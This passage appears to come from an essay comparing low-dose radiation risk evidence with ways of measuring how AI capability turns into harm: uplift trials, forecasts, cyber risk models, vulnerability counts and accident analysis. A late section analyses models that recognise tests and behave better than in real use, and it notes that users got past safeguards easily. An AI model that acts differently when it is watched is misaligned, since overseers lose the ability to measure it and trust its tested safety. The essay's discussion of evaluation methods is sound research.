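The Life Span Study also has limits that better statistics cannot remove. Wakeford and Laurier point out that its members had lived through a long war, that many healthy young men were away on military service, and that the study included only people who were still alive in 1950. Most members received their dose in a single burst, whereas regulators mostly deal with small doses spread over years.

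The recorded doses also exclude fallout and radioactivity that the bombs induced in soil and buildings. Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues argued in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk* (2025) that this omission is serious. Among 43,056 Hiroshima survivors in a separate database, they found more cancer deaths west of the explosion and inferred that men there had received over 2 sieverts from these sources. If so, some people counted as having low doses received high ones, and the low end of the dose-response curve is wrong. A commentary, *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects* (2026), objects that this is about a hundred times the established estimate of 20 to 30 mSv. Kamiya and colleagues cite an estimate of about 15 mSv for someone who spent 12 hours the next day 500 metres from the centre of the Hiroshima explosion.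 The geographical pattern is real and not fully explained, but it is weak evidence for a hundredfold error in dose.

*Beir VII*, a 2006 report by the US National Academies, used the survivors' data to estimate risks for Americans. It is the source of the familiar figure of one extra cancer among 100 people exposed to 100 mSv. Among 100,000 men exposed to that dose, the committee expected 800 extra solid cancers (range 400 to 1,600), on top of 45,500 from other causes. Among 100,000 women, it expected 1,300 (range 690 to 2,500), on top of 36,900. These wide ranges reflect both chance and judgements about how to apply Japanese data to Americans and how much to reduce the estimate for doses received slowly.

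The committee acknowledged that statistical limits make the risk below 100 mSv hard to evaluate in humans. It also relied on biology and physics, and concluded that a threshold was unlikely and that the evidence as a whole supported neither a steeper curve nor a beneficial effect.

### Nuclear workers and people with high natural exposure

Nuclear workers are a better match for the people regulators protect. They receive their doses in small amounts over a career, and they wear dosimeters that record them. INWORKS, the largest completed study of such workers, pools the records of 309,932 people in France, Britain and the United States. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports an excess relative risk of 0.52 per gray for death from solid cancer, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.77. When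 workers with more than 100 mGy were left out, the estimated risk per gray was about twice as high, though less certain.

This is strong evidence against the idea that spreading a dose over many years makes it harmless, since the slope is close to that of the bomb survivors. But a typical worker in such studies has received about 20 mGy, which at 0.52 per gray raises the risk of dying from cancer by only 1 percent. A modest difference in smoking between workers with high and low doses could produce or hide an effect of that size, and INWORKS has no individual smoking histories. ARPANSA's *Low dose exposure to ionising radiation and cancer risk* (2023), a summary by Australia's radiation regulator, describes how the researchers checked indirectly, by excluding deaths from lung cancer and from pleural cancer, which asbestos causes. The exclusions changed the slope only modestly.

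The risk estimate for British workers alone is lower. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, followed 167,003 of them for an average of 32 years and put it at 0.28 per sievert, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.53. That interval overlaps the one from INWORKS, so the results do not conflict.

The epidemiologist Richard Wakeford has raised a more difficult problem. The INWORKS slope depends on when the workers were hired, which is hard to explain if radiation causes cancer at a fixed rate. Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025), in *Worker studies and their interpretation*, reply that the groups also differ in age, birth year and length of follow-up, so their slopes need not be identical. They doubt that poor dose records from the early years are to blame, because the slope for leukaemia hardly varies with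 the date of hiring. They think it more likely that radiation adds proportionally less risk in people who smoke, and that smoking was more common in some generations than in others. This is a reasonable defence of the slope as an average across these workers, but it also means that the slope may not apply to other workforces. The researchers are still investigating the explanation.

The *healthy worker effect* also complicates worker studies. Ganesh (2009), in *News and Events*, reports that Britain's 175,000 radiation workers had lower mortality than the general population, even though their risk of cancer increased with dose. Employers hire people who are fit enough to work, and those who fall ill tend to leave. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, treat these as separate biases in their study of South Korean medical workers. The hiring bias makes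 radiation look harmless or even beneficial when researchers compare workers with the public. The survivor bias can flatten the dose-response slope among the workers themselves, because only those who stay healthy work long enough to accumulate a high dose.

The Million Person Study, which Boice has led, is meant to provide much greater statistical power. It covers about a million American workers and veterans, including nuclear power workers, industrial radiographers, medical staff and soldiers who took part in atomic tests. The researchers have published results one group at a time. An analysis of lung cancer in several of the groups found little evidence that doses spread over time raised the risk, whereas the risk clearly rose among bomb survivors. According to the table above, even two groups of a million would be too small to reliably detect the predicted effect of 10 mSv. The study's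 main advantage is that some members received much more than that over their careers.

Natural radiation offers another test. In parts of Kerala, in southern India, thorium in the beach sand exposes residents to several times the normal background dose, and in some places much more. *Background radiation and cancer incidence in Kerala, India* (Nair and colleagues, 2009) followed 69,958 residents for an average of ten and a half years and found 1,379 cancers. The excess relative risk for cancers other than leukaemia was −0.13 per gray, with a 95 percent interval of −0.58 to 0.46. That interval stretches from a substantial reduction in risk to an increase almost as large as the 0.47 per gray of the bomb survivors, so the study does not prove that such doses are safe, though opponents of the linear model often cite it as proof. It does count against a slope much steeper than that of the survivors.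 McLean and colleagues conclude more generally that even large studies of regions with high natural radiation do not consistently show extra solid cancers.

### The case for thresholds and hormesis

The best argument against a straight line starts with DNA repair. Cells constantly suffer DNA damage from their own metabolism and from copying errors, and they repair most of it. Augustine (2025), in *A better model*, argues that a little extra damage from radiation should be repaired in the same way, and that repair breaks down only when damage arrives too quickly. Augustine, a retired nuclear engineer, proposes the formula

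*C = 0.05 × r × t × (1 − e^(−r/L))*

where *C* is the probability of a fatal cancer, *r* is the dose per year in sieverts, *t* is the number of years and *L* is roughly the rate at which repair begins to fail. The part before the brackets is the ordinary linear model, and the brackets reduce it when the dose arrives slowly. With *L* at 19 mSv a year, someone who receives 1 mSv a year for 50 years has about a twentieth of the linear risk. At 110 mSv a year the two models agree.

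The formula accounts for a real biological consideration that the linear model ignores. However, Augustine chose *L* by assuming that 2 mSv a year for 50 years is a tenth as dangerous as the linear model predicts, rather than deriving it from cancer data. The formula also has no threshold, since it assigns some risk to every dose. It fits INWORKS poorly. At 10 mSv a year it gives less than half the linear risk, yet the workers' risk rises about as steeply with dose as that of people exposed all at once.

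Defenders of hormesis argue that a small dose strengthens the body's defences. Experiments do show an *adaptive response*, in which cells that receive a small "priming" dose are harmed less by a larger dose soon afterwards. According to Brenner and colleagues, priming doses of 5 to 100 mGy have reduced mutations, chromosome damage and cancer in various experiments. They add that the protection lasts only 4 to 48 hours, varies considerably between people and has never eliminated the effect of the second dose. It might help someone who receives regular small doses, but nobody has shown that it cancels the harm from those doses.

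*Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities* (2024) disputes the laboratory evidence that low doses are harmful. Researchers often treat an increase in DNA breaks after a low dose as a sign of danger, but cells also break their own DNA as a normal way of controlling genes, so more breaks do not necessarily mean more cancer. This is a fair objection to using DNA breaks as a proxy for disease, but it does not show that the breaks are harmless.

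The most striking evidence of a benefit in people came from Taiwan, where builders in the early 1980s used steel contaminated with radioactive cobalt-60 in about 1,700 apartments. Around 10,000 people lived in them for years before anyone noticed. *Is Chronic Radiation an Effective Prophylaxis Against Cancer?* (Chen et al., 2004) estimated the residents' average dose at 400 mSv and reported 7 cancer deaths, compared with about 232 expected at national rates. If that comparison had been sound, the result would have been among the most important in cancer research.

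It was unsound because the residents were much younger than the general population, and young people rarely die of cancer. *Cancer risks in a population with prolonged low dose-rate gamma-radiation exposure* (Hwang et al., 2006) compared 7,271 residents with Taiwanese people of the same age and sex, and estimated the residents' individual doses, which averaged only about 48 mSv. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared. The residents still had somewhat fewer cancers overall, but the men had 3.6 times the expected rate of leukaemia, based on 6 cases.

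In 2017 Hsieh and colleagues compared the residents with one another in *30 years follow-up and increased risks of breast cancer and leukaemia*. For each 100 mSv, the risk of leukaemia rose by about 18 percent and that of breast cancer by about 11 percent. As with the British nuclear workers, the residents seemed healthier than the public, but those with higher doses did worse than those with lower doses. The comparison among residents deserves more weight, because people who lived in the same buildings are more like one another than like the public in income, diet and medical care.

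*Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* (2018), a review sympathetic to the idea, describes a similar case in Japan, beginning with a report of unusually low cancer mortality around the Misasa hot springs, which release radon, a radioactive gas. Six years after that report, researchers grouped residents by the radon levels in their homes and found no difference in cancer mortality. The review also cautions that places with high natural radiation are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner.

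In February 2015, the NRC received three petitions to abandon the linear model on the basis of hormesis. The petitioners asked the commission to double the annual limit for workers to 10 rem, raise the public limit to the same level, a hundred times the existing one, and end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for protection rules and noted that no authoritative national or international advisory body supported using it that way. Even a reader who found the experiments persuasive could accept this decision, because granting the petitions would have meant treating a disputed benefit as certain enough to allow the public a hundred times more radiation. In 2026 the commission proposed dropping ALARA but again kept a linear model.

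### How regulators came to adopt the straight line

Some critics argue that the linear model owes its position to misconduct. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese has made this case in many papers since 2011. His main target is Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. In his Nobel lecture in December 1946, Muller denied that mutations had a threshold dose. Calabrese points out that Muller had recently read a manuscript by Ernst Caspari in which flies exposed to radiation at a low dose rate showed no increase in mutations. He accuses Muller of deceiving his audience. He also accuses the genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which endorsed the linear model in 1956, of concealing how widely its members' risk estimates differed.

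The physicist Jan Beyea answered these charges in *Environmental Research* in 2016 and 2017. He argued that Calabrese had quoted the scientists' letters selectively and mistaken ordinary disagreement for a plot. Caspari's surprising result came from a single experiment with an unexplained problem in its control flies, and Muller's response, to urge that someone repeat it, was defensible. Muller could have told his audience that contrary evidence existed, but overstating the certainty of a view is not necessarily fraud.

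The quarrel also has less bearing on today's limits than its intensity suggests. The panel that made the 1956 recommendation was concerned with inherited mutations, though a Cato Institute article that follows Calabrese's account treats the recommendation as the origin of the modern rules. The assumption about cancer developed more gradually, as the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) describes. In 1958 a United Nations committee considered the threshold and linear models equally valid for leukaemia. A year later another committee of the National Academy of Sciences said that considerable experimental evidence favoured a non-linear curve, and so presumably a threshold. In 1960 an American federal council described the linear model as an upper limit on the risk.

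The ICRP adopted the linear assumption for cancer in its 1965 recommendations. Wakeford and Laurier attribute this mainly to the excess of leukaemia among the bomb survivors, which fitted either a straight line or a threshold. Muller sat on the ICRP's main commission until that year, so his influence cannot be ruled out, but the evidence the commission considered came from people, not flies. American regulators completed the change in 1972, when the National Academy of Sciences published cancer estimates based on a straight line and the Atomic Energy Commission introduced an early form of ALARA.

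The Cato Institute article also objects that later reviews assumed the linear model and then confirmed it, but the record is more mixed. A body that had assumed its conclusion would probably have been more consistent than the Academy was. In 1980 most of the Academy's committee preferred a curve that predicts less risk at low doses than the straight line, while one member wanted a straight line and another a purely quadratic curve. The next committee returned to the linear model for most cancers in 1990.

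In a third account, *Beyond the Threshold*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi (2026) argues that the linear model was a practical tool for regulators, rather than a product of fraud or a straightforward reading of the evidence. In the 1940s regulators had mainly been concerned with small groups of medical and laboratory staff. Once they had to consider the whole public, even a tiny risk per person might add up to many cases. Record-keeping mattered too. Regulators gradually replaced daily limits with weekly, quarterly and finally annual ones, because nobody wanted to track so many people day by day. An annual total is a sufficient record of risk if every millisievert does the same harm whenever it is received, but if harm begins only above a certain daily dose, the total doesn't show whether anyone exceeded that dose.

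Higuchi borrows the term *trans-science* from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In a 1972 essay, Weinberg gave this name to questions that people can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. His leading example was low-dose radiation. He calculated that testing whether 150 millirem (1.5 mSv) raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, at the usual level of confidence, would take about 8 billion mice. The experiment is possible in principle, but nobody will ever run it. Weinberg thought scientists should say openly where their knowledge ends, because beyond that point their opinions carry no more authority than those of other citizens.

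The idea explains a good deal of this history, but whether a question is beyond science depends on what evidence people can realistically collect, and that changes over time. In 1972 researchers could not say whether doses accumulated slowly over a career caused solid cancers. INWORKS has since produced a reasonably good answer.

### What the evidence rules out

Everyone in this dispute accepts that high doses cause cancer, and most specialists accept that doses of around 100 mSv raise the risk. Brenner and colleagues report good evidence of harm from doses as low as 10 to 50 mSv received all at once, or 50 to 100 mSv received gradually. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of studies of doses below 100 mSv, which found that any threshold is probably no higher than 10 mSv. That is a fifth of what an American worker may legally receive in a year. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that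 the present limit for workers is not completely safe, even if a threshold exists.

Below about 10 mSv, researchers cannot rule out any of the competing models, because the models' predictions differ by less than the error in any feasible study. A perfect study might follow a million people who received 10 mSv and a million who did not. With the same illustrative constants as before, the steep curve predicts 2,600 extra cancers in the exposed group, the linear curve 1,000, the threshold curve none and the hormetic curve 200 fewer.

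Chance alone gives the result a margin of error of about 1,400 in either direction. If the researchers found 300 extra cancers, their 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −1,100 to 1,700. They could reject the steep curve, but not the linear, threshold or hormetic models.

Supporters of the linear model then rely mainly on human studies at somewhat higher doses and the physics of how radiation damages a cell, while supporters of a threshold or hormesis rely mainly on laboratory evidence of repair and adaptation. The two camps also disagree about who has to prove their case. The Cato Institute article objects that regulators will give up the linear model only if epidemiologists refute it, which is practically impossible because the studies would need so many people. The same problem prevents anyone from proving that a low dose is safe. At 10 mSv, reliably distinguishing the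 linear curve from the threshold curve would take about 3.8 million people in each group, and distinguishing the threshold curve from the hormetic one would take more than 80 million.

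## Measuring how AI capability turns into harm

AI has no equivalent of the Life Span Study. Nobody has followed a large population whose exposure to AI ranged from negligible to dangerous, and the harms that worry regulators most, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, have never happened. Researchers instead run trials on small groups, ask experts, build risk models from the experts' answers, and count the lesser harms that have occurred. Each method covers only some of the steps between an AI model's capabilities and the resulting harm.

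### Controlled trials of uplift

The early trials tested planning on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used language models to plan a biological attack. It had no randomly assigned comparison group. Researchers at the RAND Corporation then randomly assigned teams drawn from 45 people to use the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with the model did not produce significantly better plans. These studies could not show whether a model helps with the practical work of turning a plan into a weapon.

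*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly, in the largest trial of its kind. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone on harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

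Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The arithmetic is the same as for low doses of radiation. With a baseline success rate of 6.6 percent, a trial needs about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 1,600 to detect a 1.4-fold increase.

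Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial. Still, a modest benefit looks more likely than none, and a threefold benefit looks unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

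*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect with several of the same models. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken. Only ten people did the written tests, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online, but those flaws alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect.

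The two results are compatible because the trials measured different things. Hong's participants also needed correct answers, and their models could supply many of them, yet they gained little, so knowledge was apparently not the main obstacle for novices in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single model. The laboratory trial is therefore the better guide to what a novice working alone can do, and a regulator who relied on the computer-based trial would probably set the capability threshold too low for such novices. Neither trial covers trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Hong's trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

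The laboratory trial also contains a small dose-response study. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did not do significantly better. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation between access and outcome. This evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

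Companies have acted on much smaller trials. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and that Anthropic's internal trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A company can defend that decision as a precaution, but it cannot use a trial of ten people to work out where its model lies on the dose-response curve. The larger trial by Hong and colleagues appeared six months after the laboratory work ended, and by then the companies had newer models.

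### Expert forecasts

When a harm can't be tested in a trial, researchers ask people to estimate its probability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median specialist put the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

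These are two points on the dose-response curve that threshold-setters lack. The difference of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. But both points are opinions, and most of the specialists were wrong about a related question in the same survey. They did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but when researchers ran the test, a model released in April 2025 had already reached it.

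Forecasters have also overestimated results. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Chance does not explain the error for the AI group, since 4 successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 13 percent.

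Experts underestimated how fast models would improve and overestimated how much a model would help a novice. In a forecast of harm by a certain date, these errors may partly cancel. A capability threshold depends on how much harm a given capability leads to, regardless of when it arrives, so the errors do not cancel there. If the laboratory result is typical, experts may be overestimating the harm novices could do with a given capability, but a single trial in one field does not justify a general correction.

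Reporting only the median also obscures disagreement among forecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a tournament with 170 participants, half of them skilled general forecasters and half specialists. After discussing their estimates in groups and having a chance to revise them, the generalists and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risk of biological catastrophe. The paper nevertheless treats the forecasts as probably the best in existence, which may be right given how little other evidence there is.

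Forecasters struggle to predict even quantities with long records. FIRST, an association of computer security teams, predicted 66,000 newly published software flaws for 2026, but the actual count passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. Late that month, experts projected 96,000 by the end of the year, and the count passed that by mid-November.

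### Models that turn test scores into estimates of damage

A single question about catastrophe asks an expert to do a great deal of reasoning at once. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, breaks the question up. Its risk model for cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), begins with a set of attack scenarios. For each one, the researchers estimate the risk without AI and divide the attack into stages, using a public catalogue of hackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. Experts then consider a model's scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and judge how much a model with those scores would change each part of the attack. In outline, the calculation is

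*expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

Suppose that AI increases the number of attackers by 20 percent, the attempts each one makes by 50 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds by 30 percent and the damage from each success by 10 percent. Total expected damage is then 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 2.6 times as high, although no single change looks alarming. An expert who considers only the most visible factor could easily miss the size of the combined increase.

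SaferAI collects the judgements through a *Delphi process*, in which panel members make estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It also has language models play the role of experts, so that it can produce estimates for many scores with little effort. SaferAI combines the estimates in a network of linked probabilities, then samples from the network at random many times to get a range of results.

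The great advantage of this approach is that critics can see which assumption most affects the result and replace it. But the most important step, estimating how often real criminals would succeed from a model's score on a hacking test, still depends on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had already used experts for that step. The biology trials show that such estimates can be badly wrong, because a model may do very well on written tests but add little to what its users achieve.

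Multiplying the factors also compounds their errors. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. If all the errors point the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 5. That is a serious possibility because the same experts derive all four factors from the same scores. Language models used as experts may also share mistakes because they were trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence.

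For now, such risk models are more useful for comparing attacks and finding which measurement would most reduce the uncertainty than for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release.

### Software flaws: a harm that people can count

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so researchers can check some of these estimates against real events. Public registers list newly discovered software flaws, and several organisations record which ones attackers have used in real attacks. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

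A steady share sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the share multiplied by the total:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 |
| Exploited flaws, if the share is 1.4% in both years | 674 | 1,403 |

Doubling the number of published flaws doubles the number exploited only if the share exploited stays constant. That share was steady within 2026 but lower than in 2025, so the actual increase is smaller. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) identified 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8 percent of the flaws published that year. If 1.4 percent holds for 2026, the number of exploited flaws by mid-November was already about 59 percent higher than in all of 2025.

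Direct counts also show an increase. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45 percent. Researchers at Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose by 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Additions fell by a third as a share of published flaws, but attackers still had more newly listed flaws to use. Google's analysts, who count far fewer cases, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

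The percentage also depends on which flaws are counted. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025. The 884 above also includes older flaws that attackers first exploited that year. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock avoids dividing exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations may now register flaws, which would raise the published total without any change in the software or the attackers. The number of exploited flaws is therefore more informative for a regulator than the share.

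Even that number is an imperfect measure of harm. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. The number also lags, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published, so flaws published in 2026 have not yet done all their damage. The mix of flaws may also be changing. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, which is among the worst things a flaw can allow.

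So far, attackers do not seem to favour flaws found with AI. VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Investigators also rarely see AI used in attacks. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in 8 percent of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. That is probably an undercount, since an attacker who used a model to prepare may leave no sign of it.

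### Why finding flaws also protects people

Software makers can usually fix a flaw once it is published, so a rise in discoveries may lower the eventual harm. Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden flaws, of which attackers would find and use 100. If defenders first find and fix a random 500, attackers would find and use only about 50 of the rest. Publication also tells attackers about the 500 fixed flaws, which they can use against customers who have not yet installed the fix. If they exploit 1.4 percent of these, that adds 7, for a total of about 57. The total stays below 100 as long as attackers exploit fewer than 10 percent of the published flaws.

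Microsoft's figures are well on the safe side of that line. Hinton reports a Talos count showing that the company published 975 flaws in September 2026, of which attackers had exploited 3, and 1,415 in October, of which they had exploited 1. Before June it had averaged about 100 a month. Talos expects discoveries to peak once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. It compares them with a class of flaw that researchers first recognised in 2000, where discoveries climbed until 2005 and then declined. VulnCheck thinks that access to advanced models currently helps defenders more than attackers.

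The benefit depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Early in 2026, an autonomous AI agent run by a security company found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within seven. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But about 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication in that half-year, roughly as many as in earlier periods, even though far more flaws were available.

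The same AI capability therefore both increases and reduces harm, and the net effect depends on how fast defenders act. Radiation workers can protect themselves with measures such as shielding, but nobody uses radiation itself to remove the danger. A regulator who looked only at attack data and restricted the use of AI to find flaws might increase the damage.

### What a clean record proves

For catastrophes the available data consist mostly of the fact that nothing has happened. Statistics can say how much that is worth. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is *(1 − p)^n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

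*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*, so *p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this bound the *rule of three*. The rule also works for events over time, where *n* is the number of years and the bound is a yearly rate.

| Time without an event | Highest yearly rate consistent with it |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 |
| 3 years | 1 |
| 30 years | 0.1 |
| 200 years | 0.015 |
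| 1,000 years | 0.003 |

Three years without a catastrophe show only that the rate is below about one a year. That adds almost nothing, because everyone already believes the rate is lower, for reasons such as the difficulty of the task and the small number of people who would attempt it. The last two rows match the specialists' estimates of 1.5 and 0.3 percent a year for a major epidemic. Checking even the higher estimate would take two centuries, which is too long to be practical. Three years without an epidemic would also barely help to choose between the two estimates, since they would reduce the odds in favour of the higher one by less than 4 percent.

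The table also assumes that the danger stays constant. If a company replaces its model after six months, a clean record for that model rules out only a rate above six a year. Years of safe experience with weaker models do not count toward the total.

Laboratory tests can supply more trials than history does. A developer who runs a model 30,000 times without a dangerous failure can bound the failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, provided the runs resemble real use. But if people use the model a million times a day, that bound allows up to about 100 failures a day.

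### Errors that radiation researchers did not face

The result of an AI model test depends on how skillfully someone questions the model, unlike a dosimeter reading. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices working with the same kind of model, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never gave a model an image, although several tasks involved visual judgment. Both trials measured what these users achieved after little or no training, and more skilled users might achieve more.

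Refusals can have the same effect. On one of the tests, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero when it refused to answer. That is a reasonable way to score the product as sold, but it does not distinguish a model that refuses from one that lacks the capability. The difference matters if someone can get around the refusal, and almost 90 percent of the participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Testers need to report scores both with and without the safeguards.

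A harder problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those. The measured rate will be 2 percent. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real situations but recognises 95 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall fourfold, to 0.5 percent.

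The rule of three is also less reliable when a model can recognise tests. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate appears to be 1 percent. If the model recognised 80 percent of them, only the other 60 provide information about its real behaviour, and the bound is 5 percent. Testers do not know what proportion the model recognised, and they cannot find out by running more tests of the same kind. They need tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence from real use.

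Finally, people adapt to AI, which can change how much harm a given level of capability causes. Google's analysts think attackers may now find it easier to have AI work out a flaw from its published fix than to search for unknown flaws. Security researchers used to give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but Hinton reports that some now publish at once because they reason that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can. This gives the maker less time to prepare a fix, even if no model becomes more capable.

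The relation between capability and harm can therefore change while capability stays the same. Researchers can detect this by repeating a trial every year with the same tasks and the same model, but with newly recruited participants. If the new participants achieve more than the previous year's group, people have become better at using AI, and a capability threshold based on the earlier trial is too high.

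## Sorting AI harms by the kind of curve they may follow

The comparison with radiation has so far treated AI harm as a single response to a single dose. But even for one power plant, nuclear regulators limit the small doses that workers and neighbours receive in ordinary operation and separately analyse accidents that could release a lot of radioactivity at once. The NRC's safety goals for reactors cover only accidents, not worker protection, routine operation or sabotage.

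Routine radiation exposure causes many small, independent harms. One worker's cancer does not make a colleague's more likely, and nobody can tell which cancers the radiation caused, so regulators add up doses and try to reduce the total. Reactor accidents are rare and large, and engineers can trace their possible causes through pumps, valves and operators. Adding a pump can lower the risk without removing any radioactive material from the plant. AI regulators can similarly choose between limiting the dose and blocking the path from the dose to the harm.

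### Tracing an accident through a reactor

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) estimates how often a complex system will fail badly when too few failures have occurred to measure the rate directly. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply it to whole nuclear plants.

Analysts begin with an *initiating event*, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often it happens. They then draw an *event tree*, which branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. For each system, a *fault tree* shows which combinations of smaller failures would disable it and how probable they are. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence of events. According to an NRC fact sheet, the frequency of an outcome is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to it.

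Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years on average. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2 percent of the time. If both fail, the operators have a 90 percent chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats.

| Sequence after the power loss | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 |
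| Both fail, operators restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 0.000018 |
| Both fail, the fuel overheats | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |

This first stage gives the frequency of damage to the reactor core. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes two more stages, which estimate how much radioactivity escapes and whom it harms. If the containment building fails in one out of ten core-damage accidents, a large release happens 2 × 10^-7 times a year. If that release gives the surrounding population 1 million person-rem, the linear model predicts 1,000 cancers, or 0.0002 a year on average. The last step relies on the disputed low-dose curve, because most of the people exposed receive low doses.

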